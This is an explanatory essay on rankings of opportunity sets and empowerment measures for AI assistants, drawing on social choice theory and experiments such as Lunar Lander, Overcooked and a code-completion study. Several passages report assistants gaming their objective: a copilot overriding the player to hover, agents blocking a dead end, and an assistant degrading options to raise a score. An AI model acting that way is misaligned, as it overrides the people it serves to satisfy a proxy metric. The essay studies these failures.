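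Using the same list for both people, as each row does, doesn't settle which of them is freer. A list that is detailed about trains favours people who live near a station, and one that is detailed about cars favours people whose hire firm has more cars.

Using different lists for different people is worse. An assistant that has access to Ana's calendar and travel accounts could easily record her options as three train departures and a red car, while recording Ben's as "car". Ana would then look four times as free as Ben. Moving Ben's blue car would also leave his count at one, so the assistant would register no loss to him. Bystanders are especially at risk because an assistant usually knows less about them than about its user.

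Grouping similar options helps only if the groups are right. If all train departures count as similar, splitting "train" into twenty departures does no harm. But a designer who can choose the list can often choose the standard of similarity too, and may have good reasons to treat morning and evening trains as different. Splitting can also change Bervoets and Gravel's ranking. It places a person whose only option is "train" at the bottom, but higher if the list has two departures instead, because it treats distinct options as at least somewhat dissimilar.

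### Deriving the list of goals from a world model

Heitzig and Potham face this problem because their measure of a person's power depends on how well she could attain each goal on a list. They also require neutrality, meaning that no goal counts for more because of its content. Someone who can attain any one of k goals for sure has log₂ k bits of power. Ana therefore has 1 bit if the goals are "go by train" and "go by car", but log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits, if each of her twenty trains is a separate goal alongside the car.

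In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list of goals leaves room for mistakes and manipulation, since some goals may come in many more variations than others or be much broader. They propose to derive the list from the assistant's world model, which represents the states the world can be in and how actions lead from one to another. Each state becomes one possible goal. If the states branch like a tree, so that no two paths lead to the same state, a person's power I(s) in state s follows from her power in the states that can come next:

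2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ × Σ p(s′)^ζ × 2^I(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and p(s′) is the probability that she reaches s′ if she tries to. The factor γ, which is less than 1, discounts delay, and the exponent ζ, which is greater than 1, gives more weight to outcomes she can reach reliably. If she always succeeds and the discount is negligible, 2^I(s) is the number of states she can reach, including the present one. If paths can rejoin, the formula counts possible continuations of the path instead of states.

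This improves on a list written by hand because nobody can add goals without changing the assistant's planning model, and because Ana and Ben share one set of states. It also saves computation, since the assistant no longer has to evaluate each goal separately.

But the designer still decides how finely the model divides the world. If Ana is at home and the model has one final state for the train and one for the car, she can reach three states, including the one she is in. If it has a state for each of the twenty trains, she can reach 22. Using the same set of states for everyone doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because the model may have a separate state for each of Ana's trains but only one for all of Ben's cars.

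Dividing time more finely also raises the measure, even when it gives the person no more choice. Suppose Ana is on a non-stop train and the model divides the rest of her journey into ten stages. She will reach all ten whatever she does, so she has eleven reachable states including the present one, or about 3.5 bits. Someone choosing freely among five final destinations has six, or about 2.6 bits. Ana would still score higher if later states were discounted by 1% per stage.

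Heitzig and Potham warn more generally that decisions about the model's granularity and the choice of goals could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, and they call for independent attempts to find such faults. Outsiders can at least check a world model's predictions, and they could merge any two states that never lead to different futures. That would remove some artificial splits, but not distinctions that are real but trivial. For example, a model that can direct Ben to the right car in the car park may have to distinguish red from blue, and each colour then counts as a separate goal.

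## Valuing options by preferences a person has or might have

People who call the colour of a hire car trivial usually mean that nobody would much prefer one colour to the other. Counting options leaves out what people want by design, and measures of similarity reflect it only indirectly. Other rankings use preferences directly, and they differ mainly in whether they use one preference or many.

### The best option on the menu

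If we know what Ana prefers and she controls the choice, we can value a menu by its best option. Economists call this traditional method the indirect utility ranking. If Ana likes the train more than any car, {train, red car} ranks above {red car, blue car}. The ranking also avoids the worst results of counting options. For someone who would rather walk home than hop or crawl, {walk} ranks above both {hop} and {hop, crawl}.

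Foster derives this ranking from the axioms of monotonicity, extension and composition. Extension requires single-option menus to rank as the person ranks the options themselves, so {train} is above {red car} if Ana prefers the train. Composition is the principle that counting violates when it ranks {hop, crawl} above {walk}. Extension implies that {train} ranks at least as high as {train} and as {red car}, so composition implies that it ranks at least as high as the two combined, {train, red car}. Monotonicity implies the reverse, so {train} and {train, red car} tie. In the same way, every menu ties with the menu containing only its best option, and extension then determines how all menus rank.

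That tie is also the main objection to the ranking. Ana could lose the hire firm, the bus and the right to walk into town, and she would count as no less free as long as the train ran, just as Jill would if engineering were her only career. On this view, having a choice has no value in itself, because a person can take only one option.

### Combining quality with number

Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (1994), in *Ranking Opportunity Sets*, looked for rankings that reflect both a person's preferences and her freedom of choice. Foster describes several of their rules. One ranks sets by their best option and breaks ties by the number of options, while another ranks by number first and breaks ties by the best option. A more cautious rule ranks one set above another only when these criteria do not conflict. A fourth compares the best options, then the second-best, and so on.

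| Rule | {train} against {red car, blue car} | {train, red car} against {train, blue car} |
|---|---|---|
| Best option, then number | {train} is higher | Tie |
| Number, then best option | {red car, blue car} is higher | Tie |
| Best option and number must agree | Unranked | Tie |
| Best option, then second-best, and so on | {train} is higher | {train, red car} is higher |

The cautious rule ranks most pairs of menus. With three options, it fails to rank only one of the 21 pairs, while set inclusion fails to rank nine. With five options, Foster puts the share of pairs the cautious rule leaves unranked at about 10%.

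One could also trade quality against number by averaging them, but then adding the same option to two menus can reverse their ranking. Foster scores a menu's quality by how many options its best option equals or beats. Suppose one menu has three options and a quality of 7, and another has four options and a quality of 5. Their averages are 5 and 4.5. If both gain the same new option with a quality of 8, the averages become 6 and 6.5, so the second menu now ranks higher.

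All four rules in the table can raise a menu's rank when it gains a terrible option. Potoms and Lauwers (2012), in *Ranking opportunity sets, indirect utility and indifferences*, discuss Sen's example of someone with twelve equally good options who gains a thirteenth, being beheaded at dawn. They propose comparing menus first by their best options and then by how many options tie for best. Under their rule, adding the thirteenth option doesn't change the menu's rank, but removing one of the twelve lowers it.

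Potoms and Lauwers' rule differs from the indirect utility ranking in a single axiom. They hold that two equally good options rank above either one alone. This brings back the trouble with near-duplicates, because the rule gives credit for extra options only where the person has no reason to want them. Ben's second car counts in full if he doesn't care about colour, but the blue car counts for nothing if he slightly prefers red. Similarly, a fridge with five hundred identical cans of Coke ranks above one with fifty.

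Foster objects that all such combinations look ad hoc until someone explains why options a person will not choose should matter to her.

### Options that someone might reasonably choose

One explanation for why unwanted options can still add to a person's freedom is that somebody else in her position might choose them. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982 that we judge menus by the preferences a reasonable person could have in the agent's circumstances, and Pattanaik and Xu explored the same idea in *On Preference and Freedom* (1998). On this view, a prisoner does not become freer by learning to want nothing outside his cell, because a reasonable person in his position might still want to leave.

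Under Jones and Sugden's approach, someone still has to decide which preferences are reasonable, and a person's actual preferences may not be among them, whereas Sen stresses the person's own preferences. A state that adopted the approach would also give up some of the neutrality that Garnett wants, although it would not have to rank ways of life. It would only have to judge that no reasonable person would hold certain preferences, such as preferring to hop home rather than walk.

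A simple way to use these preferences is to count the options that some reasonable person would choose from a menu. The menu {walk, hop} then scores one, the same as {walk}, because no reasonable person would hop when they could walk. A menu of three slow buses scores three if, for each bus, some reasonable person would choose it over the other two. It therefore ranks above a menu with only a fast train, which scores one, even if everyone would prefer the train to any of the buses.

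Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, avoid this by looking at both menus together. They call an option essential to a menu if removing it would leave less freedom. One natural interpretation is that an option is essential if it is best under at least one relevant preference. To compare two menus, Puppe and Xu pool their options and count how many of the pool's essential options each menu contains. If every option is always essential, the result is the cardinality ranking. If each menu has exactly one essential option, the result is the indirect utility ranking.

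In intermediate cases, the ranking can be cyclic. Suppose everyone prefers the train to all three buses, but some people would choose a car or a bicycle over any other option.

| Menus compared | Essential options in the pool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three buses; car and bicycle | All five | Buses win, 3 to 2 |
| Car and bicycle; train | All three | Car and bicycle win, 2 to 1 |
| Train; three buses | Train | Train wins, 1 to 0 |

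The buses rank above the car and bicycle, the car and bicycle rank above the train, and the train ranks above the buses. Puppe and Xu show that their ranking is transitive only under very restrictive conditions, and conclude that a satisfactory ranking needs more information than which options are essential.

### Why freedom and preference conflict

Jones and Sugden had already found a more basic conflict. They considered three principles:

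- All single-option menus offer equally valuable freedom of choice.
- Adding an option increases that value if some reasonable person would prefer it to everything already on the menu.
- Adding an option does not increase it if no reasonable person would.

No transitive ranking can satisfy all three if every reasonable person prefers some option x to another option y. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* (Gustafsson 2019) repeats their example of a prison where the guards stop locking the cells at night but shoot anyone who comes out. Adding "stay" to {be shot} increases freedom, so {stay, be shot} ranks above {be shot}. Since {be shot} ties with {stay}, {stay, be shot} must also rank above {stay}. But the only difference between {stay, be shot} and {stay} is the option of being shot, which no reasonable person wants, so adding it should not increase freedom.

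Gustafsson thinks a believer in the value of choice could reject the second principle. The option of staying gives the prisoner a better outcome, but a choice on pain of death is hardly a model of valuable freedom. He therefore proves a theorem with a weaker principle in its place. His example has three options: buying insurance, going without it and getting it free. Reasonable people may disagree about whether to buy insurance or go without, but all of them must prefer free insurance to both. He argues that five conditions should hold if freedom of choice has value for its own sake:

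- If reasonable people could prefer either of two options, having both is better than having just one of them.
- Adding options that everyone must rank below something already on the menu does not increase the value of the choice.
- Adding options never reduces it.
- No single-option menu offers more valuable freedom of choice than another.
- The ranking is transitive.

The full menu {free, buy, skip} is no better than {free}, because everyone prefers free insurance to the other two options. It is also no worse, because adding options does no harm, so the two menus are equally good. The full menu is at least as good as {buy, skip}, which is better than {buy}. So {free} is better than {buy}, although both have only one option.

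Gustafsson gives up the first condition and concludes that freedom of choice has no intrinsic value. Others reject different conditions. Sen denies that all single-option menus offer equal freedom. He compares being ordered to read *Cymbeline*, which he would have chosen anyway, with being ordered to read about a matinee idol, which he would not have chosen, and thinks it absurd to call a person equally unfree in both cases. Gustafsson replies that Sen is describing the freedom to live as one would choose, which includes more than freedom of choice.

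The philosopher Thomas Hurka thinks that even plainly inferior options add value, because someone who chooses one of ten options is also responsible for turning down the other nine. Gustafsson answers with the example of an employee whose boss offers her, besides her present salary, any lower salary she likes, where it is hard to see what she has gained.

Sugden questions whether adding options is always harmless. A patient who must choose between a painful operation and one with side effects faces a serious decision. Adding a third operation with neither drawback makes the decision trivial. On the view that people develop by making significant choices, the patient then has less opportunity to develop. Gustafsson objects that this argument treats choice as a means to personal development, and that it would be strange to think another good offer makes people worse off.

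Jones and Sugden think the principles draw on two different values, namely how well a menu serves the preferences people might have and how much significant choosing it demands. This diagnosis is more convincing than Gustafsson's conclusion. Free insurance serves every reasonable preference better than paid insurance does, so single-option menus should differ in the first value. An obviously superior option should reduce the second. Gustafsson replies that his conditions should hold for the two values combined, but a total that includes how well menus serve people's preferences will also differ between {free} and {buy}.

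Gravel (1998), in *Ranking opportunity sets on the basis of their freedom of choice*, finds a related difficulty when people have preferences over both the option they choose and the menu they choose it from. For example, Ana might prefer taking the train when she could have hired a car over taking it when she had no alternative. Gravel defines greater freedom by set inclusion and requires these wider preferences to be consistent, in a certain sense, with an ordering of the options alone. He proves that the wider preferences can then be transitive only if they give freedom of choice no intrinsic importance. The proof relies on set inclusion, so it does not apply to other measures of freedom.

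### Preferences a person might have later

These problems are less pressing for those who value extra options only because a person may come to want them. In 1979 the economist David Kreps modeled this motive. In his model a person picks a menu now and an option from it later, once she knows what she wants, as Ana does when she keeps a car available for days with heavy luggage. Kreps proved that a complete and transitive ranking of menus fits this model exactly when it satisfies monotonicity and one further condition, which is that if adding certain options to a menu makes no difference, adding them still makes no difference after the menu has grown in other ways.

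Nehring and Puppe later showed that many freedom rankings imply a list of possible preferences, even if nobody had such a list in mind. Their result applies to any ranking that satisfies monotonicity and on which an option that adds freedom to a menu also adds freedom to every smaller part of that menu. Each such ranking has a list of preferences for which extra options add freedom exactly when at least one of them is better than everything already on the menu under some preference on the list.

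The cardinality ranking counts options, so every extra option adds freedom. A list of preferences that reproduces this ranking must include, for each option, a preference that ranks it above all the others. Someone who counts options is therefore in effect treating hopping home as a possible favourite, even if they never mention preferences.

Foster works in the other direction, from a list of preferences to a ranking of menus. One menu offers at least as much effective freedom as another if, under every preference on the list, its best option is at least as good as the other's best. If one menu's best option is better under some preferences and the other's is better under others, the menus are unranked. Adding an option increases effective freedom only if it is better than everything already on the menu under at least one preference on the list.

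The ranking can place varied menus higher without any measure of similarity. Foster imagines a film fan, Kamala, who wants dancing on some nights and fights on others. Her orderings of four films for these two moods are exact opposites, so no film ranks above another. But a menu with the film that has the most dancing and the film that has the most fights ranks above a menu with the two films in between, because it has a better film for either mood.

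This assumes that Kamala knows her mood before she picks a film. Sen suggested a stricter test for people who must choose earlier. Under this test, one menu ranks at least as high as another only if it has a single option that is, under every preference, at least as good as everything on the other menu. Neither of Kamala's menus passes, because no film suits both moods.

### An example with three options

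Suppose we ask whether Ana would have more effective freedom with her own menu or with Ben's. On ordinary days she prefers the train to a red car and a red car to a blue one. With luggage, she might prefer a red car, then a blue car, then the train. She might also develop a taste for blue and, with luggage, prefer a blue car, then a red car, then the train.

| Preferences on the list | Pairs of menus ranked, out of 21 | {train, red car} against {red car, blue car} |
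|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 21 | {train, red car} is higher |
| Ordinary day; luggage | 16 | {train, red car} is higher |
| Ordinary day; luggage; luggage and a taste for blue | 12 | Unranked |
| All six possible orders | 12 | Unranked |

With one preference, this is the indirect utility ranking. With two, it matches the common intuition that the train and a car offer more than two cars, because Ana's menu has her favourite for both kinds of day, while Ben's lacks the train. However, it does not rank {train} against {red car} any more, since each is better on some days.

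The third preference reduces the ranking to set inclusion. This happens whenever each option is the clear favourite under at least one possible preference, so all six orders aren't needed. A menu that lacks an option then cannot rank at least as high as a menu that has it, because the missing option would be best under one of the preferences. With a thousand options, a thousand such preferences are enough to leave every pair of menus unranked unless one contains the other.

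Even a modest judgement about preferences can rank many pairs of menus that set inclusion leaves unranked. Foster adapts an example from Sen in which three options are good and three are bad. Everyone prefers each good option to each bad one, but preferences may otherwise take any form. The six options make 1,953 pairs of menus. Set inclusion ranks 602 of them, or 31%, while effective freedom ranks 1,368, or 70%, including ties. This doesn't require judging which good option is best, how much better it is or how likely anyone is to want it.

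### How completing the ranking leads back to counting

Foster also offers a way to rank every pair of menus. He adds to each menu every option that something already on it equals or beats under every preference on the list, then counts the options. If the list contains only one preference, this again gives the indirect utility ranking. If it contains every possible preference, nothing is added, and the result is the ordinary count of options.

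Between these extremes, the count can depend on options that nobody wants. Under Ana's first two preferences, for an ordinary day and for luggage, the menu {red car} scores 2, because she always prefers a red car to a blue one, while {train} scores 1. The designer then adds a green car to the list of all options, which Ana always likes less than a red car but prefers to the train when she has luggage. {red car} now scores 3 and {train} still scores 1, although travelling by red car or train is the same as before.

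The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed a different way to complete the ranking. He gives each possible preference a probability and a utility function, and values a menu by the average utility of its best option:

U(A) = p₁ × max u₁(A) + … + pₘ × max uₘ(A)

Here pⱼ is the probability of preference j, and max uⱼ(A) is the highest utility of any option in A under that preference. By this calculation, the car was worth an average of 1.2 a day to Ana when she already had the train.

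Arrow's method needs more information than Foster's, because someone must supply the probability of each preference and how strongly the person would feel under it. The averages for single options also don't show how well the options complement each other. In Foster's version of Kamala's choice, the dance film has utilities of 5 and −5 in her two moods, the fight film has −3 and 3, and a middling film has 0 in both. If the moods are equally likely, each film alone averages 0, but the dance and fight films together average 4 because she can pick the one that suits her mood.

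Now suppose we know nothing about Ana's preferences and treat all six orders of train, red car and blue car as equally likely. Her favourite has a utility of 3, her second choice 2 and her last choice 1. Any single option is equally likely to be her first, second or third choice, so its expected utility is 2. Any pair includes her favourite with probability 2/3 and otherwise has her second choice, so its expected utility is (2/3) × 3 + (1/3) × 2, or about 2.67. The menu of all three has a utility of 3. Menus of the same size tie and larger menus rank higher, which is the cardinality ranking. Foster shows that this holds for any number of options if an option's utility is the number of options it equals or beats.

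The two-car menu and the train-and-car menu therefore tie again, even though Arrow's method is based entirely on preferences. A designer who won't rule out any preference can leave the probabilities open, which leaves most menus unranked, or treat all preferences as equally likely, which can lead back to counting options. Saying that almost nobody prefers hopping to walking avoids both results, but it is a judgement about what people want.

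### The case for leaving menus unranked

Arrow thought that a useful concept of freedom "must lead to a complete ordering", because people have to make decisions. Sen defends incomplete rankings on two grounds. First, as a practical matter, we can act on the comparisons we are able to make without waiting to settle the rest. Second, freedom may be inherently imprecise, in which case a measure that ranks everything misrepresents it.

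Foster's paper strengthens Sen's case by showing that, for given utilities, Arrow's method ranks one menu at least as high as another under every assignment of probabilities exactly when the effective freedom ranking does so. Where effective freedom leaves two menus unranked, some probabilities favour one and some favour the other. For example, Ana's first two preferences leave {train} and {red car} unranked. With utilities of 3, 2 and 1, the train averages 2.4 and the red car 2.3 if 70% of days are ordinary, but the train averages 2.3 and the red car 2.35 if 65% are. A complete ranking would reverse because of a difference that few assistants could estimate reliably. Leaving the two unranked shows that the answer depends on how often Ana has luggage.

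However, when a ranking is incomplete, an assistant that treats every unranked change as acceptable can leave a person with a worse menu than she started with. With all three of Ana's possible preferences on the list, {train, red car} and {blue car} are unranked, and so are {blue car} and {red car}. An assistant could replace her original menu, {train, red car}, with {blue car} and later with {red car}. Neither step is a loss according to the ranking, but Ana has lost the train and gained nothing. The assistant could prevent this by comparing each proposed menu with her original menu as well as her current one.

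## Measuring what a person can control: empowerment in AI assistants

All the rankings so far start from a list of options and assume that a person gets whichever one she picks. In practice, trains break down, and a hire firm may hand over a different car from the one Ben booked. Another approach is to start from a person's actions and work out what she can reliably bring about through them. Much of the research on goal-agnostic assistance takes this approach, with empowerment as its central measure.

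In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted to measure how well placed an animal or robot is without redesigning the measure for each species or task. They drew partly on the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players paid attention to mobility, the number of moves open to them. But they thought counting actions was not enough, because different actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different occasions.

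### Actions as signals

Their solution comes from information theory. They treat a person's action as a signal sent into the world, and the state that follows as the signal received. The more the state depends on the action, the more control the person has. Empowerment in a state s is

E(s) = max I(A; S′) = max [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)]

Here A is the person's action, or a sequence of n actions, and S′ is the state after the last of them. H(S′) is the entropy of that state, which measures in bits how uncertain we are about it before we know the action. H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the action. The difference, I(A; S′), is the mutual information. It depends on how often the person takes each action, so the formula takes its maximum over all possible frequencies. This maximum is called the channel capacity.

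Suppose each of k actions leads with certainty to a different state. Knowing the action then removes all uncertainty about the state, so empowerment is log₂ k bits, the value reached when the person takes all k actions equally often. Ana, who can choose a train or a red car, has 1 bit, and so does Ben, who can choose a red car or a blue one. Empowerment therefore ranks opportunity sets exactly as counting does when outcomes are certain and distinct.

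Empowerment also sets a scale, which Pattanaik and Xu's axioms leave open. Because the scale is logarithmic, the bits from independent choices add up. If Ana can also choose between two lunches, she has four combinations, or 2 bits. If Ben's blue car moved to Ana's hire firm, he would lose 1 bit and she would gain only 0.58.

Empowerment can differ from a count of options when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose Ben's car-hire firm has a website with one button for a red car and one for a blue car, but the firm ignores his choice and tosses a coin to decide which he gets. He has two actions and two possible outcomes, but 0 bits of empowerment, because his choice doesn't affect the outcome. If the firm instead gives him the wrong colour one time in ten, he has 0.53 bits.

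If the firm gives Ben the wrong colour every time, he is back to 1 bit, because the button again determines the colour. This makes sense if he knows about the mix-up, since he can press blue to get red. If he doesn't, he never gets the car he wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves a similar result about how much an outcome reveals about the goal a person was pursuing. Scrambling the controls so that pursuing one goal always produces another does not change this amount, even if the person can no longer attain any goal.

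### What counts as a different outcome

Klyubin and colleagues use what an agent itself perceives to decide whether two actions have different results. In their example, turning a page with the left hand has the same result as turning it with the right if only the page matters, but a different result if we include what the reader feels in each hand. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) accordingly describe empowerment as measuring both an agent's control over its environment and its ability to sense that control.

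The designer of an assistant usually decides which differences count, by choosing what the description of a state includes. If the description leaves out the colour of a car, Ben has 0 bits of empowerment. Once the designer has settled the description, nobody has to judge how similar two options are, because two actions are alike to the extent that they lead to the same states with the same probabilities.

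Pattanaik and Xu's theorem doesn't apply to empowerment, because empowerment violates two of its axioms, strict monotonicity and independence. It does satisfy indifference between single-option sets, since someone with only one possible action always has 0 bits. It also satisfies weak monotonicity, since the maximum can be reached with zero probability on an unhelpful action. If states record only the type of vehicle, {train} and {blue car} both have 0 bits, but adding a red car to each raises the first to 1 bit and leaves the second at 0. Most people would rank Ana's and Ben's menus the same way.

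### Simpler measures for assistants

A standard algorithm can compute empowerment exactly in small problems. Larger problems have too many possible action sequences for this to be practical, so designers of assistants have mostly used substitutes.

In *AvE* ("assistance via empowerment"), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) simulate a person acting at random and measure the variance of the states where the simulations end. This measure is fast enough to use while a person is at the controls, but it assumes that chance affects all states about equally, and much less than the person's actions do.

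*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) estimates how much choice a person has from the number of states she can reach in a given number of steps, or from the entropy of the state she ends up in. An assistant can estimate both quantities by observation, without a simulator of the environment. The entropy equals the mutual information between her actions and the final state when each action has only one possible outcome. Otherwise, the entropy also includes uncertainty that she does not control.

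Early experiments showed that assistants could help people without knowing their goals. In one of Du and colleagues' simulations, a person was trapped in the middle of a grid by blocks that the assistant could move. With an assistant that maximised empowerment, the person always reached the goal, in 4.8 steps on average. With an assistant that inferred the goal from two candidates, the person needed only 2.6 steps when the true goal was one of them. When it was not, the person reached the goal in only 55% of trials.

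Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, with a software copilot that wasn't given the landing site's location. The players landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot's training rewarded variance, and 17% when it did not. But when the reward for variance was too large, the copilot tended to override the player and hover instead of landing.

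Franzmeyer and colleagues found a similar problem. In one of their simulations, an assistant could help another agent by staying out of its way while it fetched an apple from a dead end. Assistants that looked far enough ahead stayed out of the way. Some that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance, because an agent in a dead end can reach few other states. A measure of how many places a person can go next may therefore fall when she gets where she wants to be.

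### When an extra option lowers the score

The substitutes also differ from empowerment in how they change when a person gains new options. As an illustration that is not from the papers, suppose a person presses one of several buttons at random and ends up somewhere on a line.

| Buttons | Reachable states | Entropy (bits) | Variance | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leads to 0, one to 10 | 2 | 1 | 25 | 1 |
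| Two, each tossing a coin between 0 and 10 | 2 | 1 | 25 | 0 |
| Two lead to 0, one to 10 | 2 | 0.92 | 22.2 | 1 |
| One each leads to 0, 5 and 10 | 3 | 1.58 | 16.7 | 1.58 |

Only empowerment distinguishes the reliable buttons in the first row from the buttons in the second, whose results depend on a coin toss. The other three measures give the same score whether a person chooses where to go or ends up there by chance.

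Adding a button for position 5 to the first pair lowers the variance from 25 to 16.7, because the new position is in the middle. This violates monotonicity. An assistant that maximised variance would therefore have a reason to remove the middle option. Klemisch-Ahlert's measure of range doesn't rise when an option is added between the extremes, but it doesn't fall either.

Adding a second button that leads to 0 lowers the entropy from 1 to 0.92 bits, although the person can still go to the same places. Entropy can also fall when the person gains a new destination. If one train goes to each of four towns and a traveller picks a train at random, the entropy of her destination is 2 bits. Adding twelve trains to a fifth town lowers the entropy to 1.31 bits, because she will probably end up there, but it raises her empowerment from 2 to 2.32 bits.

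The entropy problem comes from assuming that people act at random. Yang and colleagues make this assumption in their experiments on harm to bystanders because their assistant lacks information about how the user behaves. They estimate the mutual information between random actions and later states. In the table, that estimate would match empowerment for the coin-tossing buttons but still fall to 0.92 when one button duplicates another.

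### Using a person's actual behaviour

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead use the actions the person actually takes. Their measure, effective empowerment, is the mutual information between those actions and later states, added up over time with less weight on the distant future. Neural networks estimate it from observed behaviour. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked, a simulated cook scored 91 points with their assistant, 69 with one that acted at random and 5 with one using Du and colleagues' method. They did not test the assistant with real people.

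They also prove a link between effective empowerment and what people want. If the assistant looks far enough ahead, a person's average reward is at least proportional to the square root of her effective empowerment. The proof assumes that she tends to choose actions with higher rewards, that every state is reachable in the long run, and that her possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. The last assumption is strong because it treats every state as equally likely to matter to her. It resembles the assumption that every order of preference is equally likely, which reduced Arrow's method to counting.

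Effective empowerment can also violate monotonicity. Suppose Ana takes the train and the car equally often, for no detectable reason. For that single choice, her effective empowerment is 1 bit. She then gains a free taxi service that she likes better, and always uses it. Her action is now predictable, so it carries no information about what follows, and her effective empowerment falls to 0. Ordinary empowerment would rise to 1.58 bits.

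Ana's score also depends on how well the assistant can predict her. If she takes the car on the three days in ten when she has luggage, and the train otherwise, her effective empowerment is 0.88 bits when the description of the state omits luggage. When the description includes luggage, her score is 0 on both kinds of day, although her options are the same. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out more generally that people who pursue a goal rationally tend to become predictable, whereas maximising this kind of information requires randomness. An assistant could raise Ana's score by making the train worse until she could not decide between it and the car.

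### Control over things nobody wants

Ordinary empowerment avoids these problems because it measures what a person could do instead of what she will do. But it counts every kind of control, including control that serves no purpose.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that can let a person operate either a board of seven switches, which have nothing to do with her goals, or the controls for reaching her four goals. She acts three times. With the switches, she can flip any one or do nothing at each step, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the goal controls, she can reach any one of the four goals at the first, second or third step, or reach none, which makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment gives her the switches, so she cannot reach any of her goals.

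This example counts whole histories, so reaching a goal early differs from reaching it late. Klyubin and colleagues' original definition considers only the final state, but the result is the same. After three steps, the switches have 64 possible settings, or 6 bits, while the person with the other controls is at one of four goals or still at the start, which gives 2.32 bits. Adding more switches can make the gap arbitrarily large. The problem resembles the earlier example of a fridge with five hundred identical cans, but merging duplicates doesn't help here because the switches lead to different states.

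The two kinds of score often agree in less contrived cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments in which every outcome was a possible goal. They ranked 50 states in each, once by empowerment and once by a score based on how reliably a person could attain her goals. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean they always agreed. Agreement was more likely in these environments because they contained no useless switches.

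Empowerment also doesn't measure whether a person could use the control she has. Heitzig and Potham object that it ignores bounded rationality, the limits on how well people can reason and plan. A control panel with a thousand buttons, each with a different effect, gives about 10 bits of empowerment even to someone who doesn't know what any of them does.

People sometimes want to give up options. Myers and colleagues note that having a child leaves a family with far fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but that nobody wants an assistant to stand in the way of having children.

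### A coding assistant that leaves decisions to the programmer

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) report the most substantial recent test with real users in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They trained language models to complete code while a programmer types. Such assistants often start well but then continue on a wrong assumption, and the programmer has to find and fix the mistake. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that would write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer had a decision to make.

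They started with attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems, written by a language model in place of a human. They cut each program at a random point and used another language model to estimate the probability of the text that followed. They then trained the assistant to write the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold, and to stop there. This required no human ratings or guesses about the programmer's goal.

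The method relates to empowerment because the mutual information between a programmer's next word and the later text cannot exceed the entropy of that word. If the next word is easy to predict, choosing it gives the programmer little control, so the assistant may as well write it. But a word that is hard to predict doesn't always give the programmer much control. The method finds unpredictable choices, so it may pick out the name of a variable even when the name makes no difference to what the program does.

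Ellis and colleagues tested the assistant with 18 people in a double-blind study. Each participant worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One was the trained assistant, and the other was the same model without the training, limited to suggestions of 20 tokens (words or parts of words).

| | Trained assistant | Untrained assistant |
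|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per participant | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The differences in enjoyment (p = 0.015), acceptance and deletions were statistically significant, but the difference in relevance was not (p = 0.24). The trained assistant's acceptance rate was 31% higher in relative terms, but participants did not want most of either assistant's suggestions. Because the trained assistant made fewer suggestions, participants accepted only about 17 from it on average, compared with about 21 from the other.

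It is hard to tell how much of the preference is due to empowerment, because people may simply have liked that the trained assistant interrupted less often and wrote about half as much each time. Comparing it with an untrained assistant limited to shorter suggestions would have helped separate the two explanations. This study also used a low threshold, a probability of about 6% for the whole continuation, whereas the simulations used about 80%. Ten tokens in a row can pass the lower threshold if each is about 76% likely, so the assistant's suggestions could go somewhat beyond the obvious.

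Enjoying an assistant doesn't show that it leaves a person with more control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, concludes that systems optimised for short-term user satisfaction may learn behaviour that undermines people's long-term empowerment.

The simulations measured success more directly. A language model played the programmer on 554 competitive programming problems, accepting or rejecting each suggestion and adding its own code. The table gives the share of problems solved with the trained assistant and with the best alternative for the same model.

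| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Trained to empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The trained assistant did best in all six pairings, though its two-percentage-point lead in the fifth row is within the margin of error. The 2025 abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* reports an average improvement of 192% over a baseline that learned to copy human-style code. In the detailed results, the improvement over that baseline with 20-token suggestions ranges from 31% to 191%. The abstract published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 leaves out the 192% figure.

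The simulations compared the assistant only with other assistants, so they don't show how many problems the programmer would have solved alone. Ellis and colleagues also caution that everyday code often differs from competition problems and may need a better way of estimating what is predictable. In all these tests, the programmer had a fixed problem to solve. The tests show that leaving the unpredictable parts to the programmer can help with that problem, but they didn't measure whether it also left the programmer able to write a wider range of programs.

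## Equalising options across people, and why this leads back to counting

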